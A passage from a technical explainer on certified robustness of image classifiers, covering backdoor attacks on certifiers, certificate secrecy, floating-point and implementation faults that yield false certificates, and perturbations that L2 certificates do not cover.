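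A victim who tests the network on clean images sees almost nothing wrong. In the fourth row, the attacker also trained the network to classify triggered images correctly, and its accuracy on them stayed at 98.6 per cent. The drop of up to 95 percentage points that Lorenz and colleagues attribute to 1 per cent of poisoned data comes from this row, where the attacker controlled the training. In their main MNIST experiments, poisoned data alone caused a drop of at most 77 points.

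The attack in the third row still caused errors, although the network certified almost as many images with the trigger as without it. Averaged over five radii, the poisoned networks with certifiable training classified only 8.8 per cent of triggered images correctly. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that training for a large radius taught the network to give arbitrary labels with wide margins. The certifier would then still issue certificates, but mostly for wrong labels, which may be worse for the user than issuing none.

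How much damage refusals do depends on the fallback. If the certifier refuses a share a of inputs, the average cost per input is

cost of the network + a × cost of the fallback.

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a network to classify an image. In the second row, the share of images sent to a person (a) rises from 2.8 to 66.2 per cent when every image carries the trigger. By that estimate, the average time per image rises about 23-fold. Lorenz and colleagues also describe an app store that sends every program it cannot certify to human reviewers. An attacker who puts the trigger into a widely used software library could overwhelm those reviewers and block legitimate updates.

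Three existing defences against backdoors gave little protection. Two of them look for signs that a trigger favours one class, and this trigger favours none. The third removes units that are mostly inactive on clean images. After it removed three-quarters of the units in one layer, the certified share of triggered images rose from 15.6 to 38.0 per cent, still far below the 90.8 per cent for clean images. Lorenz and colleagues recommend a fallback that can handle the full load, and call for guarantees on how often an attacker can force a refusal. The networks were small, and on a larger one the certifier already failed for most clean images at all but the smallest radii. The experiments covered only bound-based certifiers, though Lorenz and colleagues expect smoothing to be vulnerable to similar backdoors.

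### Whether to keep certificates secret

Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only appropriate defence against their attack is to keep certificates and class probabilities highly confidential. In *Position* (2025), Cullen, Montague and colleagues repeat that only people with trusted access to a model should see its certificates, but they also call for open code that outsiders can audit.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Releasing the code but restricting the certificates doesn't meet this standard, because a certificate can't serve as the key. A key is independent of the cipher, and its owner can replace it. A certificate follows from the network and the input, so anyone who has both can compute it.

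Keeping certificates secret therefore gains nothing against a white-box attacker. In two attacks from 2023, the attacker computes the certificates and does not depend on the owner to publish them. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* uses smoothing to compute a certified radius for every pixel's label, then uses the radii to guide existing attacks. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* does much the same for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network. The Shadow Attack does not need published certificates for smoothed classifiers either, because it optimises the base network's output on noisy images.

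Hiding only the radius does little to stop an attacker who lacks the weights. Cullen and colleagues point out that anyone can reconstruct it from the class probabilities and σ. In some of their experiments, an attack that overestimated σ by 50 per cent still found smaller changes than other attacks did. They therefore advise owners to release only the label.

Restricting the output to labels seems to make attacks much harder. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) ran three label-only attacks on smoothed ImageNet classifiers, with up to 2,000 queries for each of 200 images. The average successful change was at least 30 times the certified radius. In the ImageNet experiment of Cullen and colleagues, where the attacker could use gradients and vote shares, the median change was 2.3 times the certified radius. The networks and noise levels differ, so comparing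 these figures gives only a rough idea of how much the extra access helps.

Random sampling causes part of the difficulty. Label-only attacks usually locate the boundary by binary search, but near the boundary a smoothed classifier may return different labels for the same image. Maho and colleagues found that using fewer noisy copies made their attacks less effective, although it also makes the certificates smaller. An attacker could average repeated queries to reduce this randomness, or train a substitute network and attack that. Cullen and colleagues concede that secrecy would make building a substitute harder but would not stop a determined attacker, and they did not test how well secrecy works.

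The certificates gave the attacker only a modest advantage, reducing the median change to the input by about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. Withholding them protects only inputs beyond the certified radius, which the owner's guarantee does not cover, and it deprives users of the information they need to decide whether a particular answer is stable enough to act on. If the weights really are secret, releasing only labels is a reasonable extra obstacle, but the certified guarantee should not depend on it.

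In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues raise a broader objection that applies whether or not certificates are public. They argue that users will take a certificate as evidence that nobody has tampered with the input, even though attacked inputs can have certificates too. They consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable signal a user can act on. They also respond to the view that partial protection is better than none, arguing that certificates presented as guarantees are likely to make users neglect other defences. This is a prediction about how people behave, and the paper offers no study of users of certified classifiers to support it.

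## How a certificate can fail inside its own ball

The proofs behind certificates apply to one fixed mathematical function over the real numbers. A deployed classifier computes with limited precision, and the certifier usually does too. If either departs from the function in the proof, an adversarial example can exist within the certified radius.

The usual number format, float32, keeps 24 significant binary digits and rounds every result to the nearest number it can store. In this format the running example, f(x) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), no longer always equals max(x1, x2). The input (0.5, −1) has class 1 and a true radius of 0.5. In exact arithmetic the point (2⁻²⁵, −1) also has class 1, because its first coordinate is positive. In float32, x1 − x2 = 1 + 2⁻²⁵ needs 26 digits and rounds to 1, so f comes out as −1 + 1 = 0 and the class is 0. The label therefore changes at a point inside the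 certified ball, about 0.00000003 from its boundary.

### Searching among neighbouring numbers

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, designed an attack for errors of this size. Ordinary gradient attacks miss them because rounding errors do not follow the gradient and there are too many stored numbers to try. Their rounding search has three steps:

1. It finds the direction to the decision boundary from the linear formula for the input's region. To get this formula, the attacker sets the weights leaving every "off" unit to zero and multiplies the layers' matrices together. Subtracting the current class's row from the target class's row gives the direction. If a step crosses into another region, the attacker recomputes it.
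2. It moves the input in that direction by the certified radius.
3. It tests neighbouring floating-point values. For each coordinate of the change, it picks at random the value itself, one of the two next larger numbers or one of the two next smaller ones. It succeeds if the label changes and the change is no longer than the certified radius.

Rounding can also make the computed length of the change shorter than its true length. Jin and colleagues therefore used two definitions of success. The weaker one requires only that the length computed by ordinary software be within the radius, while the stricter one requires a proven upper bound on the length to be within it. The table gives success rates in per cent, which would all be zero for a sound certifier.

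| Classifier | Certifier | Weaker definition | Stricter definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 inputs | exact formula | over 50 | about 5 |
| Linear support vector machines, pairs of MNIST digits | exact formula | up to 23.2 | up to 0.16 |
| ReLU network, 1 hidden unit | β-CROWN | 2.6 | not tested |
| ReLU network, 100 hidden units | mixed-integer solver | 15.8 | not tested |
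| The same, trained with positive hidden weights | mixed-integer solver | 60.8 | not tested |

The rate for random linear classifiers levels off near 50 per cent because the attack works only when the radius is too large, and software rounds the radius up about half the time. The violations are tiny. In one MNIST example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful change measured 333.6087764918924.

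For the neural networks, the attackers found an adversarial example by moving in steps of 0.00001, then chose its exact distance as the radius to certify. The verifier should have rejected this radius every time, but a user would be misled only if they chose a radius almost equal to r*.

Subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is not always enough, because the error in a computed radius grows with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers with up to 1,000 inputs whose computed radius was too large by up to about 1,000. The radii were above 10¹⁶, so the relative error was tiny, but the absolute error would exceed any margin chosen for ordinary images. A sound margin has to come from a bound on the errors in the particular calculation.

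### Faults in a reference implementation

A programming mistake can inflate a radius far more than rounding does. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three faults that an attacker could exploit in the Lipschitz certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson released with their 2021 method for training "globally robust" networks.

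The most damaging flaw is in the code that estimates each layer's spectral norm. It repeatedly rescales a vector to length 1, dividing by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero. If the vector is much shorter than 10⁻⁹, the rescaled vector comes out far too short, and the code underestimates the norm. An attacker can cause this without changing the network's answers by repeatedly halving all the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubling those in the last. ReLU passes the factor of one half through unchanged, so the two changes cancel.

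Tobler and colleagues did this to an MNIST network with 98.45 per cent accuracy and no robustness training. The certifier then reported that 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58. The researchers found an adversarial example within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so more than 86 per cent of the certificates were false. Someone could publish such a network with a high robustness figure, and anyone who checked it with this certifier would get the same figure.

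The code also mishandled ties. It was supposed to compare the winning class with its rivals, but it left out every class whose score equalled the highest. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained and the code certified any radius. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. The origin is one such point in the running example. A white-box attacker can search for these points by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues found them for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

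The remaining fault is a rounding error. For weights near 10⁻³⁸, the code computes a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero, so it again certifies every radius.

### Bounding a layer's norm from above

Even with the rescaling corrected, the norm calculation would be unsound, because it uses power iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from below. Power iteration starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where M is the layer's weight matrix. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is ‖Mv‖₂/‖v‖₂, the factor by which M stretches the current v. It can never exceed the spectral norm, and it is usually too low if the iteration stops early. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the most-stretched direction, the estimate may never reach the norm. In either case, underestimating the norm makes the certified radius too large.

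Gram iteration, which Tobler and colleagues used instead, approaches the norm from above. It relies on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It also uses the fact that MᵀM has exactly the square of M's spectral norm. Starting from A₀ = M, the method computes Aₖ₊₁ = AₖᵀAₖ, and after n steps

‖M‖₂ ≤ (‖Aₙ‖_F)^(1/2ⁿ).

Each step squares the matrix's singular values, so the largest soon dominates the sum and the bound tightens quickly. Stopping early leaves the bound higher than necessary, which reduces the certified radius, but the certificate is still sound.

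The first layer of the running example, in the version without a direct path from input to output, computes x1 − x2, x2 and −x2. Its spectral norm is 1.8478. Starting power iteration from the vector (1, 0) gives these estimates:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 2.0000 |
| 1 | 1.7321 | 1.8612 |
| 2 | 1.8439 | 1.8480 |
| 3 | 1.8476 | 1.8478 |

An underestimated norm can still produce a valid certificate. Multiplying the layers' norms overestimates this network's constant so much that even the first power estimate, 1.0000, would give (0.8, 0.8) a radius of only 0.46, below the true 1.131. Networks designed to have a tight constant have less slack to offset such an error.

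Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The program computes with exact fractions and accounts for the error whenever it rounds. It took 17 minutes to bound the norms of an MNIST network with eight hidden layers and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. The share of test images it certified was at most 0.3 percentage points below that of the unverified code. The proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and it assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic.

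### A sound certifier and a rounded network

That last assumption leaves a gap. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) used the verified certifier and its three networks to test whether the slack in a Lipschitz certificate is large enough to cover the network's rounding errors.

Rounding can make a certificate fail. By bisecting between test images and adversarial examples, Murray found certified inputs very close to the decision boundary whose float32 labels changed within the certified radius. But those radii were between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary test images and changes with 8-bit pixel values found no false certificate. The search was incomplete, so false certificates may still exist at those radii, but rounding seems to be a minor risk for a network that its user trained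 and runs in float32.

A network from an untrusted supplier is more dangerous, because an attacker who sets the weights can enlarge the rounding errors. Suppose the attacker adds B = 2²² = 4,194,304 to the running example's score and then subtracts it. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, so a certifier still gives (0.8, −0.5) its true radius of 0.8. But float32 numbers just above B are 0.5 apart, so adding and subtracting B turns any positive score below 0.25 into 0. The deployed network therefore assigns class 0 to (0.2, −0.5), which is only 0.6 from the certified point.

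Murray made much the same change to the MNIST network, adding a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3, but Murray found an adversarial example within that radius for 24 of them. The same change produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of those issued. Rounding can move the network's output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, so the rounded network is not Lipschitz and a larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem.

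Exact verifiers lack even the margin for error that a Lipschitz certificate has. Murray credits Jia and Rinard as the first to exploit this, in 2021, by looking for inputs almost exactly one certified radius from the boundary. Jin and colleagues explain that Jia and Rinard obtained these inputs by changing the brightness of test images, so their false certificates apply to the altered images and not to the originals. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in a complete verifier's mixed-integer solver to build networks with a backdoor that the verifier failed to detect. Sound bound-propagation verifiers do not share this weakness.

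### The same weights on different machines

A verifier can be free of numerical errors and still describe a different function from the one that runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as a particular machine computes it. The results can differ because floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms:

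| Calculation | Exact | float32 | float64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A ReLU network can contain such a sum and behave normally when the result is 1 but swap the classes when it is 0. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic always gets 1. The order or precision of the machine's arithmetic triggers the swap, so the attacker does not have to add anything to the input. Szász and colleagues built networks of this kind, and every verifier they tested failed to bound what the deployed network computed.

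Interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number, can by itself still miss the machine's result if the machine performs the operations in a different order. For the second calculation in the table, it returns the interval from 1 to 1, which excludes the 0 that a machine using the first order would produce in float32. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. A verifier would have to cover every order the machine might use, and Szász and colleagues argue that this is much harder computationally. They suggest using fixed-point arithmetic instead, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

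To plant such a switch, the attacker must supply the network and know enough about the machine that will run it. A user can make this harder by certifying and deploying the network with the same software, hardware and precision. It also helps to run a strong attack on the deployed program, which may reveal that the network's classes have swapped.

### When the noise is not random enough

Randomized smoothing is also vulnerable to rounding errors, and it depends on a random number generator. Jin and colleagues broke up to 21.1 per cent of the certificates for a smoothed MNIST classifier, although the certifier's stated error probability was 0.1 per cent.

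Rounding is probably not the main reason these certificates failed. The attack's success rate was highest when the noise had σ = 7 and the vote used 100 noisy copies. The rate fell to 4.8 per cent with 10,000 copies, and to 0.05 per cent when σ was also reduced to 1. More samples make the votes more reliable without making the arithmetic more precise. The attack tried 1,000 altered images for each certificate, and the software returned the leading class however close the vote was, so some labels near a tie would have changed by chance. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the certifier's error probability.

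An attacker who could predict the noise would have a more dependable method. If the software starts its generator from a fixed or guessable seed, the attacker can compute the noise in advance. The deployed classifier is then a vote over, for example, 100 known shifts of the input, and the attacker can look for a change that carries most of those shifted copies across the boundary. The smoothing theorem doesn't cover this vote, because it applies to a vote over the full Gaussian distribution. The stated error probability also assumes that the noise is independent of the input, which is false if the attacker chooses the input after computing the noise. Fresh noise from an unpredictable generator restores this independence.

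A faulty or tampered generator can also corrupt the certificate. Suppose the software adds noise with σ = 0.25 to the running example while the radius formula uses 0.5. At (0.8, 0.8), a noisy copy gets class 0 about once in two million draws, so there is about a 95 per cent chance that all 100,000 copies get class 1. If they do, the certifier returns its maximum radius, 1.906, but the true radius of the classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25 is 1.324. Checking the variance of the noise would expose this fault, but an attacker who controls the generator could keep the variance correct and choose noise that keeps the copies out of class 0.

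### Preprocessing with true jumps

Many systems process an input before the network receives it. If this step has a known Lipschitz constant, the certifier can include that constant. Rounding and thresholding have no such constant because their outputs jump, whereas a ReLU is continuous at its kink. A certificate for the network alone does not cover these jumps.

Suppose the software thresholds the raw input before passing it to the network, replacing every coordinate of at least 0.5 with 1 and every smaller one with 0, as a program might do to clean up a scanned page. If the raw input is (0.501, 0.2), the network in the running example receives (1, 0), where f = 1 and the certified radius is 1. Lowering the first raw coordinate by 0.002 changes the network's input to (0, 0), and the class changes. The certificate is still valid, but it covers changes to the network's input, while the attacker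 changes the raw input.

Rounding pixel values to the nearest multiple of 1/255 causes smaller jumps, but there can be thousands of them. Rounding moves each value by at most 1/510. For two raw images x and x′ with d values each, the rounded images q(x) and q(x′) therefore satisfy

‖q(x′) − q(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖₂ + √d/255.

For a CIFAR-10 image, the last term is 0.217, larger than the common certified radius of 0.141. Even if every value in the original image is an exact multiple of 1/255, an attacker can raise or lower each of the 3,072 values by slightly more than 1/510. Rounding then increases the L2 size of the change from about 0.109 to 0.217.

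The safe correction depends on which inputs the system accepts. If the original and every possible altered image are 8-bit files, rounding changes nothing and the certificate holds. If only the original is sure to lie on the 8-bit grid, halving the radius is sound, because rounding can at most double the change to each value. For arbitrary raw inputs, the certifier has to subtract √d/255 from the radius, which may leave nothing.

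Smoothing avoids this problem if the software adds the noise before the preprocessing. The preprocessing is then part of the base classifier, which may contain any number of jumps. If the software adds the noise afterwards, the certificate again covers only the processed input.

### What sound arithmetic costs

Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic with outward rounding to protect the radius calculation from rounding errors. The program replaces each number with an interval, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation, and reports the lower end of the final interval as the certified radius. This reduced their attack's success rate to zero on random linear classifiers under both definitions, but they did not test it on neural networks.

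For the network's own rounding, Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and subtracts two error bounds. An input passes at radius ε if, for every rival class,

computed margin − L·ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

E_centre bounds the difference between the computed and the exact margin at the input, and E_ball bounds it everywhere in the ball. Both are necessary because the Lipschitz bound applies only to the exact network, so the proof must convert from rounded to exact arithmetic at the input and back at the altered input. The error bounds hold for any order of summation within a unit, so they cover one of the machine differences that Szász and colleagues exploit. They do not cover specialised hardware that departs from standard floating-point rules.

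The table gives the percentage of test images that are correctly classified and certified. Before deployment, a user can also run the network in float64 and use the measurements to tighten the error bounds, as in the last column.

| Network | L2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Sound for float32 | Sound, with float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
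| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images have a large norm compared with the certified radius. A network with the same hidden layers lost less than 1 percentage point on handwritten characters. The certifier rejected every false certificate from Murray's earlier tests and certified nothing at the standard radii on the networks with inflated biases.

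Each certificate took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray also sped up Gram iteration by running it in float64 and adding a bound on its rounding error. For the CIFAR-10 network, this took 19.5 seconds instead of many hours.

Accounting for rounding operation by operation can reduce the number of certified inputs much more. ERAN, a verifier based on linear bounds, verified 49.43 per cent of Fashion MNIST images when it analysed the network in float64, but only 0.02 per cent in its float32 mode. The comparison favours Murray's method, since all the networks were trained for Lipschitz certificates. Neither tool certified any inputs with 16-bit numbers.

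Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a proof assistant, but wrote the certifier as about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The certifier's exact-arithmetic core gives the same results as the verified Dafny program on the three image networks. This makes a fault like those in the 2021 code less likely but does not rule one out.

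## Which attacks the L2 ball does not cover

Even with sound arithmetic, a certificate covers only changes whose L2 size is below its radius, and the usual radii are small. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A viewer would not notice if every value rose by 1/255, but this change has an L2 size of √3,072/255 ≈ 0.217, which is larger than the customary radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141.

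Inside an L2 ball of radius 36/255, one colour value can move by almost 36 steps of 1/255 if all the others stay fixed. If all 3,072 values move equally, each can move by at most 0.65 of a step. Values in an 8-bit image file move in whole steps, so an attacker who stays inside the ball can change at most 1,295 of them. The same radius covers a smaller uniform change on larger images. *LipShiFT* (2025) also uses 36/255 as its target on Tiny ImageNet, whose images have 12,288 values, so a uniform change there can be only 0.32 of a step.

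### Converting between norms

Three other measures of size are common. The L∞ size of a change δ is the largest change to any single value, the L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L0 size is the number of values that change. For an input with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂.

The factor √d appears because changing each of the d values by a gives an L2 size of √(d·a²) = a√d. If every value must stay between 0 and 1, no value can change by more than 1, so ‖δ‖₂ is also at most the square root of the number of changed values (the L0 size).

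An L2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of R/√d and an L1 radius of R. It also covers every change to fewer than R² values, however much each changes. The table applies these rules to a CIFAR-10 image.

| L2 radius | L∞ radius, in steps of 1/255 | L1 radius | Values an attacker may change freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141 | 0.65 | 0.141 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 2 | 3 |

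A certificate covers changing one pixel to any colour only if its L2 radius exceeds √3 ≈ 1.73. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, a common benchmark, each value can change by at most 8 steps, but the total change can have an L2 size of up to 1.74. Neither this L∞ ball nor the L2 ball of radius 0.141 contains the other, so a result for one cannot replace a result for the other.

A change outside the certified ball does not necessarily alter the label. If the input (0.8, −0.5) of the running example is treated as a two-pixel picture, a one-pixel shift with wraparound swaps its two coordinates. The L2 size of this change is 1.838, more than twice the true radius of 0.8. But f(x) = max(x1, x2) has the same value after the swap, so no such shift can change the class.

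### Shifts, rotations and warps

The L2 norm compares values at fixed positions, so a small shift of the whole picture counts as a large change. Suppose a 32 × 32 picture is black on the left half and white on the right. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 32 pixels completely in all three colours, for an L2 size of √96 ≈ 9.8. Shifting it by a fraction t of a pixel gives a size of 9.8t, so a radius of 0.141 covers shifts of up to about one-seventieth of a pixel.

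An attacker can exploit this without the weights or a gradient, because there are few enough shifts to try them all. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested vision transformers on 169 combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts, first in whole-pixel steps up to six pixels in each direction, then in half-pixel steps up to three. When an image counted as correct only if the network classified every shifted version correctly, two ordinary models lost 25 and 14 per cent of their original accuracy. Two models designed to ignore shifts lost 2 per cent and less than 1 per cent. A competing design kept its accuracy under whole-pixel shifts, which it handles exactly, but lost a little under half-pixel shifts.

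A network that resists shifts may not resist other movements. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes changes that make a convolutional network much more robust to shifts but not significantly more robust to rotation or scaling. Rotation moves some pixels a long way. For example, turning a 32 × 32 picture by 10 degrees moves its corners by almost four pixels.

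The software that moves an image also has kinks of its own. To shift an image by a fraction of a pixel, it has to compute values between the original pixels, usually by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the nearest pixels. If a pixel has value b and its neighbours in the same row have values a and c, sampling the row t pixels further along gives

b + t(c − a)/2 + |t|(a − 2b + c)/2, for t between −1 and 1.

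The absolute value produces a kink at t = 0, because the pixel blends with c for positive t and with a for negative t. So every unshifted image lies at a possible kink, as (0.8, 0.8) lies on the kink of the running example.

Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, construct an example in which the margin after a shift of t pixels is 0.12 + 0.1t − 0.2|t|. A linear calculation that omits the 0.2|t| term predicts a positive margin for every shift of up to one pixel in either direction. The actual margin reaches zero at t = −0.4, and 30 per cent of the shifts in that one-pixel range change the label.

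These kinks also make it unsafe to test each kind of movement separately. Suppose a rotation moves a pixel by u and a shift moves it by v. The kink term then depends on |u + v|, but adding the results of separate tests gives |u| + |v|. The two are equal if either movement is zero, but for u = 1 and v = −1 the first is 0 and the second is 2. On CIFAR-10, a search based on the joint formula found 51 label changes, compared with 41 for a search based on the separate axes.

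The gain in prediction was smaller. Across 16,384 transformed versions of 256 photographs, the joint formula had an error rate of 10.23 per cent in predicting whether the label would change, compared with 11.97 per cent for the separate tests. Measuring the network's response numerically lowered the error rate to 10.00 per cent but took more computation. Bounja and Sakat do not claim a certificate for any of these results.

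Scaling, shearing and free-form warps, in which each pixel moves by its own small amount, have large L2 sizes for the same reason as shifts. Some attackers therefore measure warps by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much brightness moves and how far. Moving a bright dot by one pixel is a small change in Wasserstein distance, and moving it farther is a larger one. The L2 distance is the same whether the dot moves by one pixel or across the whole picture.

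### Colour and lighting

A change in lighting alters nearly every colour value in a picture, so even a slight change can produce a large L2 distance. For a CIFAR-10 picture with a root-mean-square colour value of 0.5, dimming by 1 per cent produces an L2 distance of 0.277, about twice the usual radius.

Colour changes can be much larger. Ghiasi and colleagues describe one attack that keeps each pixel's brightness fixed, defined as the largest of its three colour values, and searches for the smallest change in saturation that causes a misclassification. In their example, the search ends at zero saturation, which leaves a grey picture whose subject a person still recognises.

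Removing the saturation from one pixel with the faint tint (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This is an L2 change of 0.1414, which already exceeds the radius of 36/255, or 0.1412. If all 1,024 pixels have the same tint, the L2 change across the image is 4.5. The Shadow Attack uses this weakness too, since its smooth changes of brightness can be far larger than any certified radius.

### Patches and physical objects

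A patch attack can change the pixels in a small area of the image to any colour. A 5 × 5 patch covers 2.4 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image, and in a corner it seldom hides anything important. Yet the change can have an L2 norm as large as √75 ≈ 8.7, 61 times the usual radius. The 4 × 4 white square that Lorenz and colleagues used to trigger their backdoor on MNIST changes the image by an L2 norm of up to 4.

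How much a patch can do depends on which inputs the network relies on, and the L2 radius does not capture this. In the running example, an attacker who can set one coordinate to any value cannot change the classification at (0.8, 0.8), because the other coordinate keeps the maximum at 0.8 or more. At (0.8, −0.5), the same attacker succeeds by replacing the first coordinate with any negative number.

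An attacker who uses a physical object, such as a sticker on a road sign, controls the scene and not the pixel values, so the same sticker has no fixed L2 size. If a square sticker is four pixels wide in the camera's colour picture and changes every value by 0.5, its L2 size is 3.5. When the car has covered half the distance to the sign, the sticker is eight pixels wide and its L2 size is 6.9. A physical attack is harder than a digital one because it also has to work from many distances, angles and lighting conditions, but an attacker with the weights can simulate these conditions and optimise the sticker over all of them.

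Camera movement can be a problem even without an attacker. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) studies a network that detects whether a runway is visible, to help pilots decide whether to continue landing. A homography is the rule that converts one camera view of a flat surface into another. Its verifier certified only 16 per cent of the test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres, and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree.

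The paper presents these figures as evidence of limited robustness, which is plausible because the network had no robustness training. But the figures are lower bounds, because the verifier replaces each pixel's true curve with piecewise-linear limits, so some of the images it rejected may be safe.

### Inputs with no original

An attacker who can submit any input does not have to start from a picture that the classifier gets right. An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that people would label without hesitation but the classifier labels wrongly. There is no original picture to measure a distance from, so no L2 ball applies, whatever its radius.

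Such inputs are easy to find. The largest LipNeXt model for CIFAR-10 classifies 92.7 per cent of the test images correctly, so it misclassifies about 730 of the 10,000 ordinary photographs. An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer can use an image generator. With the classifier's weights, the attacker can also follow its gradient back through the generator to find settings that produce a suitable image.

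### When the ball is too large

A ball large enough to cover patches and shifts would also contain inputs that should have a different label. Tramèr and colleagues call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples when the correct label changes but the classifier's output does not. Suppose the correct class in the running example is 1 only if the larger coordinate exceeds 0.5. The nearest class 0 input to (0.8, 0.8) is then (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.424. The network's true radius at (0.8, 0.8) is 1.131, so any certificate above 0.424 proves that the network makes a mistake inside the ball.

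No L2 radius for photographs includes every change that leaves the object recognisable and excludes every change that replaces it. In one example, a change of L2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and in another a change of size 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. Random noise of the same size leaves the original animal perfectly recognisable. A classifier that ignores all changes of size 22 gives the strawberry the same label as the hermit crab, but if it reacts to some of those changes, it may also react to noise.

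A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task. A perfect measure would put every picture closer to all pictures with the same correct label than to any picture with a different label. A program with one labelled example of each class could then classify any new picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

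Tramèr and colleagues tested how often the problem occurs on MNIST. Their software altered 100 digits under each of several limits, using the training image of a different class that came closest to each digit after small rotations and shifts. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label.

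| Limit on the change | Method | Successful alterations (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.3 | software | 21 |
| L∞, 0.3 | by hand | 26 |
| L∞, 0.4 | software | 37 |
| L∞, 0.4 | by hand | 88 |
| L0, as few pixels as possible | software | 55 |

A network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at an L∞ radius of 0.4 classified the altered digits. On the 100 digits that the software had altered within this limit, its answer matched the original label 96 per cent of the time and the label people gave the altered version only 63 per cent of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time.

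An L∞ radius of 0.4 is achievable on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. A program that rounds every value to 0 or 1 undoes any change smaller than 0.5 to a purely black or white pixel. It therefore also erases a grey stroke of strength 0.4, which a person can still see. On the successful alterations at 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 to 27 per cent for five networks trained or designed for robustness. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

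These figures do not apply to the L2 radii in common use. The successful L0 alterations changed an average of 26 pixels, about the area of a 5 × 5 patch, and their L2 size could be as large as 5. An attacker limited to a radius of 0.141 can hardly redraw anything in a clear photograph. The danger of such redrawing grows with the radius, which limits how far certificates can usefully improve.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for the same error on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255. They attacked an adversarially trained network, which has no certificates, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 altered test images. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the misclassified images. The researchers accepted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did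 so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, and in 39 per cent of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent. If people can also label every image that the network got right, average human accuracy on all 10,000 altered images would be about 90 per cent. This matches the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues had predicted from how robustness grows with model size and data.

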